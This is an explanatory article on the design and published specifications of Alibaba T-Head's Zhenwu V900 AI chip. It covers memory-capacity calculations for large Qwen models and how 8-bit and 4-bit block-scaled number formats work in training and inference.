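# Design and specifications of Alibaba's Zhenwu V900 AI chip

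## What is the Zhenwu V900, and what has been published about it?

T-Head, the chip design unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, designed the Zhenwu V900 (真武V900), a data-centre chip for training and running artificial intelligence models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented it on 22 September 2026 in his keynote at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual technology conference, in Hangzhou. T-Head plans mass production and sales for the first quarter of 2027.

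T-Head's chips include the Hanguang 800, an AI chip from 2019; the Yitian 710, a server processor from 2021; and the current Zhenwu series, according to *亮出“中国最强AI芯片”还不够，平头哥又甩出一手开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. T-Head has consistently designed chips for Alibaba's own needs, tested them inside the group and then offered them to outside customers, mostly through the cloud. It unveiled two other Zhenwu chips in 2026 before the V900: the 810E in January, as the market research firm TrendForce notes, and the M890, the V900's direct predecessor, in May.

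Alibaba intends the V900 for both training and inference. Training sets an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by processing a very large body of data. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. The two stages put the most load on different parts of a chip, so a general claim about "performance" is of little use to a buyer.

### How to judge an accelerator

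An accelerator, which engineers also call a card, is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models. It works beside a general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and assigns the work. A language model consists mainly of large tables of parameters, and to produce text the machine multiplies incoming data by one table after another and adds up the products. Most of an accelerator's silicon is therefore used for units that multiply and add, thousands of them side by side, whereas much of a general-purpose processor's silicon is used for circuits that determine what to do next.

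Four quantities describe how well an AI accelerator performs. Computing speed is how many arithmetic operations it can perform per second, measured in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). A FLOPS figure is meaningful only with a number format, such as FP32 (32 bits), FP8 (8 bits) or FP4 (4 bits), because the same chip processes shorter numbers faster. Memory capacity is how much data the accelerator's own memory holds, in gigabytes (GB). Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip reads that memory, in GB or terabytes (TB) per second. Inter-chip bandwidth is how fast one accelerator exchanges data with its neighbours, which matters when a model is too large for one chip.

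People confuse these measures, especially memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Some market commentators compare the V900's 216 GB of capacity with the 2.4 TB/s of bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 960PR accelerator. 理財周刊's *阿里自封「真武V900」中國最強AI晶片！一場提前兩季的量產豪賭* (2026), a sceptical article in a Taiwanese financial weekly, rightly objects that these are different dimensions, since capacity is how much data the memory can hold and bandwidth is how fast data can move in or out of it.

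All four quantities are public for Huawei's Ascend 960DT, so a calculation for that chip can show how they work together. 理財周刊 lists 288 GB of memory, 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 2.2 TB/s between chips, and 2 petaFLOPS in FP8 or 4 petaFLOPS in FP4. A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second. If the chip runs a model of 100 billion parameters in FP8, each parameter takes up one byte, so the model takes up 100 GB and fits in the chip's memory.

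To write one token (a word or piece of a word), the chip has to read every parameter once and use it in one multiplication and one addition.

- The arithmetic comes to 200 billion operations. At 2 petaFLOPS that takes 0.1 milliseconds.
- The reading comes to 100 GB. At 9.6 TB/s that takes 10.4 milliseconds.

The arithmetic units are therefore idle about 99% of the time, and the chip generates at most 96 tokens a second for a single text. A chip with ten times the FLOPS but the same memory would not generate that text any faster.

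Operators get around the problem by serving many users together, so that the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to everyone's text. With 104 texts in progress, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters, 10.4 milliseconds. Beyond that point, computing speed limits output to 10,000 tokens a second for all users combined. Real systems stay below both limits. They must also read the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model continue a text without re-reading all of it, which adds to the memory traffic.

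Training falls on the other side of the line. The chip handles thousands of tokens for each reading of the parameters, so computing speed usually governs. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six operations per parameter per token, which gives

training time = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOPS × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the model's own arithmetic reaches in practice. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand chips of 2 petaFLOPS each would need 11.6 days at 30% utilisation, which 理財周刊 associates with a badly tuned cluster, and 5.8 days at 60%, which it associates with a good one. Engineers care about utilisation as much as about the peak because doubling either one halves the training time.

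Waiting accounts for much of the lost utilisation. When engineers split a model over many accelerators, each chip holds part of the tables and has to pass partial results to the others before the next step can begin. Huawei has put the loss at more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters of 100,000 processors, 理財周刊 reports. Huawei sells equipment meant to fix this, so the figure deserves some caution, but the problem is familiar, and the usual remedy is fast links between chips.

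### The published specifications

Alibaba gave figures for the V900 in a press release, on T-Head's product page and in Wu's keynote, and these only partly overlap. The press release, Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy*, is dated 22 September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026) relays the entries from the product page's specification sheet, which it calls "basic", and also draws on Simon Sharwood's report for the technology site The Register. 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型，2032年阿里云数据中心规模将超20GW* (2026) covers the keynote.

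| Specification | Published value | Where Alibaba published it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 216 GB | T-Head's product page and the press release |
| Inter-chip bandwidth | 1,200 GB/s | T-Head's product page and the press release |
| Native number formats | FP32 down to FP4 | T-Head's product page; the press release names only FP8 and FP4 |
| Performance | Three times that of the Zhenwu M890 | Press release and keynote |
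| Largest cluster | Up to 500,000 chips | Press release and keynote |

The first two rows are the most reliable, because both are plain quantities with units and both appear in two places. From them we can calculate that a V900 would need 0.18 seconds to send the whole contents of its memory to other chips at 1,200 GB/s. Alibaba does not state whether the 1,200 GB/s counts traffic in one direction or both combined. Manufacturers use both conventions, and the choice changes the calculated time by a factor of two.

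Native support for a format means that the circuits calculate in it directly, without first converting the numbers into a longer format. A chip can support FP32 natively but run it at a small fraction of its FP4 speed, so the V900's range of native formats, from FP32 to FP4, doesn't show how fast it is in each. ChinaTechNews.com reports that T-Head reworked the Tensor Core, the unit that does most of the multiplying, for better precision in FP8 and FP4, and added options for MXFP8 and MXFP4, formats in which a block of numbers shares one scaling factor.

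In the remaining two rows, "three times" is a ratio for which Alibaba gives no number format or test, and the 500,000 figure describes the network around the chip more than the chip itself. In the full press release, carried by Media OutReach Newswire as *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), Alibaba attributes the 500,000 figure to a new server that combines the V900 with T-Head's switch, network and storage chips.

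Chinese-language coverage adds some description but hardly any numbers. 赵 (2026), in *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市*, written for China Science Daily, reports that T-Head built the V900 for models with trillions of parameters and that more than a thousand of the chips can work together as one. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*, mentions T-Head's "proprietary parallel computing architecture". All accelerators have parallel architectures, and the phrase doesn't specify the number of arithmetic units or the clock speed, which would distinguish this one.

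Most of the September announcement repeated Alibaba's May 2026 roadmap, which TrendForce reported at the time. The roadmap already listed a V900 with 216 GB of memory, 1,200 GB/s of bandwidth between chips and three times the performance of the M890, and all three figures were unchanged in September. They are best read as design targets that T-Head has confirmed, since the chip has not reached mass production and has no buyers who could check them. The September announcement added the 500,000-chip cluster and brought the production date forward from the third quarter of 2027.

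量子位 also quotes Wu as telling the audience that the V900 currently has the strongest computing performance of any AI chip in China. ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026) presents this as a claim by Alibaba. The table's five specifications cannot settle the claim because none of them is a computing speed.

### What T-Head has not published

A day after the keynote, Downing (2026) remarked in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* that "even a theoretical FLOPS figure remains elusive". The following day, 理財周刊 reviewed the official material and the foreign coverage and did not find FLOPS in any of the usual formats, memory bandwidth, power draw, the manufacturing process or the foundry (the company that makes the chip to T-Head's design). The announcements also omit the memory type, die layout and price.

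| Unpublished figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| FLOPS in any number format | Without it nobody can estimate the length of a training run or compare the chip's peak speed with a rival's. |
| Memory type | It narrows down the likely bandwidth, and it determines which firms can supply the memory. |
| Memory bandwidth | It caps the speed at which the chip can write a text for a single user. |
| Power draw | Every 100 watts per chip add 50 megawatts to a cluster of 500,000, before cooling. |
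| Manufacturing process and foundry | They largely determine how much arithmetic a watt buys and how many chips Alibaba can obtain. |
| Die layout | One large piece of silicon and several small ones in a package differ in how many usable chips come out of each wafer. |
| Price | Alibaba promises lower inference costs, and no one can check this without knowing what the chip costs. |

The most serious omissions are FLOPS and memory bandwidth. They are two of the four quantities engineers use to judge an accelerator, and both of the calculations for the Ascend 960DT depend on them. For the V900, one can establish only that a 100 GB model fits. Readers can't safely assume a typical value for the missing figures, because even Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 960 have memory bandwidths of 2.4 and 9.6 TB/s. The 100-billion-parameter model would write a single text at no more than 24 tokens a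 second at the lower bandwidth, compared with 96 at the higher one. Alibaba's announcements are compatible with either bandwidth, or with one outside that range.

Wu's target is more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, so the V900's power draw matters. If each chip drew 1,000 watts (an assumed round number), the chips in one full-size cluster would use 500 megawatts, a fortieth of 20 gigawatts. At half the wattage, Alibaba could run twice as many chips on the same supply. This is why 理財周刊 asks for performance per watt and per dollar, and gives little weight to performance stated only as a multiple of an older chip's.

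Rivals do publish such details. Huawei presented its new chip technology a week before Alibaba's conference, and 理財周刊 was able to list the 960DT's FP8 and FP4 speeds and its memory bandwidth. On a product page for one of its Ascend SuperPoDs, a tightly linked group of up to 1,024 accelerators, Huawei lists a computing speed of up to 1 exaFLOPS in FP8, or roughly 1 petaFLOPS per chip, and a 100-kilowatt power supply with liquid cooling. T-Head has also disclosed more in the past, at least about memory. The 810E had 96 GB of HBM2e, according to a Chinese report cited by TrendForce. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and "2e" identifies the generation, from which an engineer can roughly estimate the bandwidth. For the V900, the press release gives only "216 GB of GPU memory", without specifying the type.

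Alibaba has not said why it withheld these figures. Some may not be final, since a manufacturer can still adjust clock speed and power limits before mass production. United States export controls largely keep Chinese firms from using the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and it is unclear whether Alibaba works with SMIC, a Chinese foundry short of capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited by ChinaTechNews.com. Alibaba may have withheld the process as well as the foundry's name because the process would help identify the foundry. That reason applies less to memory bandwidth, and T-Head would have risked little by publishing a preliminary FLOPS figure if the chip is as fast as Wu maintains.

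No new specifications have appeared in the weeks since September. On 23 September T-Head announced that it was opening more of the software for its Zhenwu chips, and 量子位 reports that architecture information for the series is now public too, so that customers can write their own low-level code. This could eventually make it possible to work out some of the missing figures. However, the article describes a customer working with the 810E and the M890, which exist in quantity, and developers were still asking T-Head for more detail about the hardware.

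On 19 November, the day of Alibaba's quarterly results, Alibaba Cloud issued an official statement on the V900, which 凤凰网科技's *阿里云真武V900芯片明年一季度量产，AI超节点集群可扩至50万卡* (2026) reproduces. The statement repeated the production date, the 500,000-chip cluster and the claim to the strongest computing performance among Chinese-designed AI chips, again without a FLOPS figure. 新浪财经's *吴泳铭：平头哥三代GPU加速推进，正成为阿里全栈AI的支撑底座* (2026) reports that Wu spoke to analysts the same day about supply chains and production, and named a successor, the J900, for 2028. A week later, EconoTimes' *Alibaba Plans Zhenwu V900 Chip Mass Production in First Quarter of 2027* still relied on the September announcement, repeating its "216 GB" and "three times" figures.

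## What does 216 GB of memory allow?

An accelerator calculates at full speed only with data in its own memory, so the 216 GB limits how large a model and how much text a given number of V900s can handle. The memory must always hold the model's parameters. Inference also needs space for the KV cache. Training needs space for gradients, which record how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error, and for optimizer state, the running averages that the training software uses to calculate the next adjustment to the parameters.

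### Parameters

Alibaba's next large language models set a useful test. Alibaba Cloud projects that Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 will have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. In MXFP4 a parameter takes 4.25 bits: four for the number and a quarter of a bit for its share of the block's scaling factor. At the upper end of the range, that gives

10 trillion × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 5.3 TB.

Dividing by 216 GB gives 24.6, so the parameters need 25 V900s. They would need 37 M890s, which have 144 GB each, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*. MXFP8 takes 8.25 bits per parameter, which nearly doubles both counts. The table also includes the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's flagship model when it announced the V900.

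| Model and format | Size of the parameters | V900s needed | M890s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion parameters, MXFP4 | 5.3 TB | 25 | 37 |
| 10 trillion parameters, MXFP8 | 10.3 TB | 48 | 72 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, MXFP4 | 1.3 TB | 6 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, MXFP8 | 2.5 TB | 12 | 18 |

Qwen3.8-Max is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters sit in groups called experts, and the model uses only a few of these for each token. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 95 billion active parameters per token, about 4% of the total. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may use any of the experts.

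Real installations need more chips than the table shows. *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a deployment guide for the widely used inference software vLLM, lists the open version of the model at 1.45 TiB (1.6 TB) in MXFP4. This is a quarter more than the calculation gives, presumably because some of the tables remain in longer formats. The guide adds about a fifth to the model's size, bringing the requirement to 1.9 TB in MXFP4 and 3.0 TB in FP8. According to the guide, the simplest way of splitting the model works only with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 chips, because the number of chips has to divide the model's 64 attention heads evenly.

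Under these rules, 16 V900s are enough to hold the model in FP8, with 3.5 TB between them, whereas 16 M890s have only 2.3 TB, so an operator would need 32. In MXFP4, eight V900s fall just short at 1.7 TB, so an operator would need 16 of either chip. Having 50% more memory per chip can therefore halve the number of chips or leave it unchanged, depending on how much memory the model needs.

Alibaba Cloud rents out groups of 64 M890s with 9,216 GB of memory in total, and says they can run mixture-of-experts models with 10 trillion parameters (钟, 2026, *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型*). That many parameters would fit in MXFP4 with 3.9 TB left over but would not fit in MXFP8, so Alibaba's figure must assume around four bits per parameter for most of the model. Sixty-four V900s would have 13.8 TB, enough to hold the parameters in either format.

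### The KV cache

To produce the next token, a language model looks back at the earlier tokens of the text. Each layer, one of the successive stages of the model, uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which determines how much the token matters at this point, and a value, which carries the information the token contributes. Neither changes as the text grows. The software therefore computes them once and keeps them in the KV cache, whose size is

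bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value.

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A layer makes several such comparisons in parallel, and the number of key-value heads is the number of separate sets of keys and values it stores for them. The head size is the length of each list. A model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and one byte per value needs 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 1 = 122,880 bytes, or about 123 KB, per token.

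The cache for a text of a million tokens takes up 123 GB, which is 57% of a V900's memory and 85% of an M890's. All users share the model's parameters, but each text needs its own cache, so ten texts of this length would take up 1.2 TB, nearly as much as all the parameters of Qwen3.8-Max in MXFP4.

Long texts have become common because of AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many steps. An agent's context fills up with instructions, documents, code and tool output, and NVIDIA lists the KV cache as one of the limiting factors as the context grows. Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache. In Qwen3.8, only 23 of the 92 layers keep a full cache, with 4 key-value heads of size 256. The other 69 use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. By the formula, with one byte per value, the full cache in those 23 layers takes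 47 KB per token, or 47 GB for a million tokens. If all 92 layers kept a full cache, a million tokens would take 188 GB.

The number of users a group of chips can serve still depends largely on the length of the texts. In a test that vLLM describes, the software set aside 70 GiB (75 GB) for the cache, apparently on each of eight chips. This was enough for 25 texts of 262,144 tokens, the longest that Qwen3.8 handles without an extension, or 506 texts of 9,240 tokens.

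Sixteen M890s, with 144 GB each, have about 0.7 TB left after loading Qwen3.8 in MXFP4, while sixteen V900s, with 216 GB each, have about 1.9 TB left. The parameters take up the same amount of memory on both, so 1.5 times the total memory leaves 2.6 times as much room for users' texts, before subtracting space for other working data.

### Training

Training takes far more memory per parameter. A common rule for training with 16-bit numbers and Adam, a standard optimizer, is 16 bytes:

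- 2 bytes for the parameter in the 16-bit format the chip multiplies with
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a second copy of the parameter in FP32, because a single adjustment is often so small that rounding to 16 bits would erase it
- 8 bytes for the optimizer state, which in Adam consists of two FP32 numbers: a running average of recent gradients and one of their squares

A model with ten trillion parameters then needs 160 TB, thirty times what it takes up in MXFP4 for inference. Holding that much takes 741 V900s or 1,112 M890s. Qwen3.8-Max would need 38.4 TB, or 178 V900s.

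These counts exclude activations, the intermediate results of each layer, which the chip needs again to compute the gradients. Their size depends on how much text the chips process at once. Engineers can discard some activations and recompute them later, which saves memory but requires more arithmetic. T-Head says more than a thousand V900s can work as one system. A thousand have 216 TB of memory, which would hold the 160 TB and leave 56 TB for activations.

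A different optimizer can lower the total. Alibaba's Qwen team used a newer one, Muon, for a preview of the Qwen 4 architecture in August, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for the PyTorch software. Muon keeps one running average instead of Adam's two. If it handled nearly all the parameters, the memory requirement would drop to about 12 bytes per parameter, and 10 trillion parameters would need 120 TB, or 556 V900s.

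All these chip counts are minimums for holding one copy of the model during training. A developer would use many more chips to finish in a reasonable time.

### Why fewer, larger memories help

When Alibaba Cloud first ran Qwen3.8 on the M890 in July, it explained that the model's parameters have to be spread over dozens of closely linked chips, as 凤凰网科技's *阿里云灵骏真武M890超节点成功适配Qwen3.8，上线百炼提供推理服务* (2026) reports. Spreading them adds time. 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* describes two methods that operators combine for this model. They cut the attention tables into pieces, so that each chip multiplies with one piece and the chips then add their partial sums together. They also place different experts on different chips, so the software has to send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results.

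Both methods send data over the links between chips, which are much slower than a chip's own memory. *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (Jessie Wu, 2026) lists less splitting and less data movement as the benefits of the V900's larger memory.

In Qwen3.8, the partial sum for one token is a list of 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB at two bytes each. One common way to add up such lists is to pass pieces of them around a ring of chips. With *n* chips, this takes 2 × (*n* − 1) steps and moves 2 × (*n* − 1) × 16 KB over the links in total. The FP8 version of the model needed 16 V900s or 32 M890s. For each token and each sum, the V900s would take 30 steps and move about 0.5 MB, while the M890s would take 62 steps and move about 1 MB. Each chip sends almost the same amount in both cases, but the steps happen one after another, and the arithmetic often has to wait for the last one. T-Head's switch chips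 permit shorter routes than a ring, so the real numbers will be lower, but they still tend to rise with the number of chips.

Using fewer chips can make reading the model slower, because each chip has to read more of it. The 10-trillion-parameter model in MXFP4 puts about 212 GB on each of 25 V900s, or about 144 GB on each of 37 M890s. The V900s will take longer to read the whole model unless each one reads its memory about one and a half times as fast as an M890.

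### How fast can the chip read its memory?

Inference has two phases, and memory capacity is a poor guide to the speed of either. First, in prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once and fills the KV cache. Then, in decode, it generates the answer token by token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, finds that computing speed limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode. According to *FengHuang* (2025), Qwen3, an earlier Alibaba model, reads roughly 100 times as much data per arithmetic operation in decode as in prefill.

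T-Head has not given the V900's memory bandwidth, so any example has to use a hypothetical speed. Suppose that the memory is full and the chip has to read all of it once to move every text forward by one token:

- At 4 TB/s, reading 216 GB takes 54 milliseconds, which allows at most 18.5 tokens a second for each text.
- At 8 TB/s it takes 27 milliseconds, which allows at most 37.

Both speeds are realistic for a current accelerator, but neither is an estimate for the V900. Google's TPU 8t, which also has 216 GB, reads its memory at about 6.5 TB/s and would need 33 milliseconds to read all of it.

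A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its parameters for each token, which makes it fast when few people use it. A busy server loses most of this advantage. Qwen3.8 picks 10 of its 512 routed experts for each token, and if the choice were random, 128 texts in progress would together need 92% of the experts at every step, so the chip would read nearly the whole model. It would also have to read the KV cache of every text, and because no two texts share a cache, serving more users does not reduce the amount of data read per text. According to the review, this part of the work remains limited by memory bandwidth however many texts the chip handles together.

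Models can also generate more than one token per memory read. Qwen3.8 has a small extra part that guesses the next few tokens, which the full model then checks in one pass. With three guesses at a time, vLLM measured 307 tokens a second for a single user on 16 Nvidia chips, compared with 130 without guessing.

The reading time is a lower bound, and the actual time can be much longer. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) calculated the reading time for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by dividing the combined size of the parameters and KV cache by peak bandwidth, then compared it with measured times for a single text. The calculated time was only 19 to 31% of the measured time on Nvidia's H100, and 35 to 81% on the L4, a much slower chip. The share was lower on the H100 because other delays make up more of the total when memory is faster. These were small models, and fixed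 delays would probably matter less on a chip that has 216 GB to read at every step.

Large memory isn't always fast. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) recommends chips with more capacity and deliberately lower bandwidth for customers smaller than the biggest cloud companies, because the fastest memory is scarce. Slow memory would suit the V900 badly, because Alibaba is one of the biggest cloud companies and the chip has to train models as well as run them.

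## How does the chip calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers?

The chip counts in the previous section are based on parameters that take a little over four or eight bits each. Numbers that short can express few distinct values, so a model's accuracy depends on how well the chip and its software fit the model's numbers to those values.

T-Head's older Zhenwu M890 already supported formats from FP32 down to FP4, according to KrASIA's *T-Head unveils Zhenwu M890 chip*. In the V900, T-Head changed how the hardware handles the short formats.

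### Sign, exponent and fraction

A floating-point number has three parts. The sign takes one bit. The exponent sets the rough size as a power of two, and the fraction (or mantissa) picks a point between that power of two and the next:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^exponent.

Engineers name the short formats after the lengths of these parts. E2M1, the format behind FP4, has two exponent bits and one fraction bit, which gives eight magnitudes:

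| Exponent bits | Fraction bit 0 | Fraction bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 4 | 6 |

The formula omits the 1 at the lowest exponent, because otherwise the format could not represent zero. Counting both signs, the format has 15 distinct values, since plus zero and minus zero are the same number. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* calls this a codebook with 15 marks. The values are 0.5 apart near zero and 2 apart at the top, so 5 must be rounded to 4 or 6.

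FP8 has two versions. E4M3 has eight values between one power of two and the next and reaches ±448, while E5M2 has four and reaches ±57,344. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point 8* assigns E4M3 to the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and E5M2 to the backward pass, which computes the gradients during training, because gradients vary more in size. Most experiments use BF16 as their reference, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, compared with 23 fraction bits in FP32.

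### What the matrix unit does

The V900's Tensor Core is a matrix unit, a circuit that multiplies two small tables of numbers in one instruction. For each entry of the result, it takes a row from one table and a column from the other, multiplies their numbers in pairs and adds the products.

Hardware multiplies two fractions much as in long multiplication, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other. An FP32 fraction has 24 binary digits, counting the leading 1, so one multiplication involves 24 × 24 = 576 single-digit products. BF16 needs 64, E4M3 needs 16 and E2M1 needs 4. A designer can therefore fit many more narrow multipliers into the same area, and the same wires carry twice as many 4-bit numbers as 8-bit numbers per clock cycle.

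The gain in speed is much smaller than these counts suggest. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports that two versions of NVIDIA's Blackwell hardware, the GB200 and the GB300, both run MXFP8 at twice the speed of BF16. The GB200 runs FP4 at four times the speed of BF16, and the GB300 at six times. The gain is limited partly because the unit adds the products in FP32 whatever the length of the inputs, so the adders don't shrink along with the multipliers.

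FP4 is thus twice as fast as FP8 on one of these chips and three times as fast on the other. The ratio depends on how much silicon the designer gives each format, and T-Head has not published the ratio for the V900.

### How a block of numbers shares a scale

Most parameters of a language model are far smaller than 0.5. Rounding them directly to E2M1 would turn everything below 0.25 into zero. The software therefore divides the numbers by a scale before rounding them, and stores the scale so that the chip can undo the division.

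The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware standards, set rules for this in its microscaling formats, the "MX" in MXFP8 and MXFP4. Each block of 32 neighbouring values shares one 8-bit scale, which is always a power of two between 2⁻¹²⁷ and 2¹²⁷. NVIDIA converts a block to MXFP4 as follows:

1. Find the largest magnitude in the block and divide it by 6, the largest E2M1 value.
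2. Round the result up to the next power of two. This is the scale.
3. Divide every value in the block by the scale and round it to the nearest E2M1 value.
4. Store the 32 short numbers and the scale.

To multiply two such blocks, the matrix unit first works only with the short numbers and applies the scales once at the end:

contribution of a block = scale of A × scale of B × sum of (short A × short B).

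Multiplying by a power of two only changes the exponent, so the last step needs very little circuitry.

NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses the same E2M1 numbers but puts only 16 of them in a block and stores the scale in E4M3, which can represent values between powers of two. The smaller blocks raise the storage from 4.25 to 4.5 bits per value. E4M3 also covers a much narrower range than the power-of-two scale, so NVFP4 adds an FP32 scale for the whole table. To find that scale, the software has to read through the table in memory an extra time before converting any values. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026), which proposes a competing format, describes the extra scaling as a heavy overhead but agrees that NVFP4 is more accurate than MXFP4.

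### A worked example

Suppose a small block holds the values 0.11, −0.42, 0.9 and 5.2. MXFP4 divides the largest value by 6, which gives 0.87, and rounds this up to a scale of 1. Dividing by 1 leaves the values unchanged, and rounding them gives 0, −0.5, 1 and 6, so the 0.11 is lost.

Without the 5.2, the largest value is 0.9, so the scale is 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.15, rounded up to 0.25. Dividing the values by 0.25 gives 0.44, −1.68 and 3.6, which round to 0.5, −1.5 and 4. Multiplying these by 0.25 gives 0.125, −0.375 and 1.

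The table also includes results for MXFP8 with E4M3 numbers and for an E4M3 scale like NVFP4's, but without NVFP4's scale for the whole tensor.

| Original | MXFP4 | MXFP4 without the 5.2 | E4M3 scale | E4M3 scale without the 5.2 | MXFP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.109 |
| −0.42 | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.438 | −0.469 | −0.406 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.875 |
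| 5.2 | 6 | – | 5.25 | – | 5 |

Only putting the 0.11 and the 5.2 in separate blocks keeps the 0.11 from rounding to zero; a finer scale does not. This is a reason to use small blocks, since one outlier can make up to 31 other values round to zero in a block of 32 but at most 15 in a block of 16.

The scale format mostly affects the large values. The 5.2 comes back as 6 with a power-of-two scale, an error of 15%, and as 5.25 with the finer one, an error of 1%. Without the 5.2 in the block, the finer scale brings 0.9 closer to its true value but moves 0.11 further away. Power-of-two scales do worst when the largest value in a block is slightly above 3. The scale then rounds up to 1, the largest value becomes 3, and the block doesn't use 4 or 6. Rounding the scale down would avoid this, but the largest value would then exceed 6 and the format would have to reduce it to 6. *Pretraining Large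 Language Models with NVFP4* links this to trouble in training.

MXFP8 uses the same block and the same kind of scale as MXFP4, but keeps all four values within 4% of the originals. The standard's coarse scales are therefore much less of a problem for 8-bit formats than for 4-bit formats.

### What T-Head changed in the V900

According to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip*, T-Head added more scale formats and block sizes for MXFP8 and MXFP4, and reworked the Tensor Core to improve "instruction precision" in FP8 and FP4.

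The Open Compute Project's standard has one scale format and one block size for both 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, so T-Head's additions must go beyond it. The most likely additions are smaller blocks and finer scales, which address the two weaknesses in the example. But T-Head has not said which scale formats and block sizes it added, and the published description doesn't mention NVFP4. A chip that accepts blocks of 16 with an E4M3 scale could do most of NVFP4's arithmetic and leave the scale for the whole table to software. This matters to customers because NVIDIA now releases its open models in NVFP4. If the V900 can't handle the format, customers would have to convert the numbers again, which adds more rounding errors, or start from the larger BF16 version.

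"Instruction precision" is vague, but it could refer to the precision of the running total in which the matrix unit adds up its products. A total with too few bits loses small contributions. In BF16, the next value after 256 is 258, so adding 0.5 to 256 has no effect, even if the chip repeats the addition many times. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with 550 billion parameters, describes how training became unstable after NVIDIA changed one sum of gradients from FP32 to BF16 to reduce network traffic. About 8 trillion tokens into training, the model's error suddenly rose, and training became stable again only after NVIDIA returned to an earlier checkpoint and restored FP32. That sum took place outside the matrix unit, but a total with too few bits inside it would lose small numbers in the same way. T-Head has not published how many bits the V900 uses for its totals.

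In its launch statement, as 赵 reports it, T-Head mentions high-precision training and low- and ultra-low-precision inference, but does not promise 4-bit training.

### Can developers train a model in four bits?

Researchers compare formats mainly by the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens twice, once mostly in FP8 and once mostly in NVFP4. The loss in NVFP4 stayed within 1% of the FP8 run for most of the training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. The finished models scored as follows, in per cent:

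| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

Outside programming, most differences look like noise, with some scores rising and others falling. NVIDIA suspects an unlucky final measurement on the programming benchmark MBPP+, but the HumanEval+ score also fell, by 2.5 points, so a small real loss seems more likely.

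NVIDIA had to change more than the number format to get this result. Training broke down when every linear layer (the layers that multiply by a table of parameters) was in FP4, so NVIDIA kept 16% of them in BF16, mostly at the end of the network. It also changed how gradients are rounded. Ordinary rounding always turns 2.25 into 2, and over a long run such errors accumulate in one direction. Stochastic rounding turns 2.25 into 3 a quarter of the time and into 2 otherwise, so the average is still 2.25. Blackwell chips have an instruction for this, but T-Head has not said whether the V900 has one.

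To handle outliers, NVIDIA also applied a random Hadamard transform to the inputs for one of the gradient calculations before rounding them. The transform spreads an outlier over its neighbours. For example, it can turn 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, which E2M1 can represent. A matching transform on the other table cancels the effect in the product.

NVIDIA also grouped the parameters into square blocks of 16 by 16. Training reads a table of parameters along its rows in the forward pass and along its columns in the backward pass, so with blocks of 1 by 16 the same parameter would be rounded differently in each pass.

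The complete recipe leaves much of the model outside FP4:

| Part of the training | Format |
|---|---|
| Most linear layers | NVFP4 |
| About 15% of the linear layers, mostly the last ones | BF16 or MXFP8 |
| Attention calculations, embeddings, normalisation, output layer | BF16 or FP32 |
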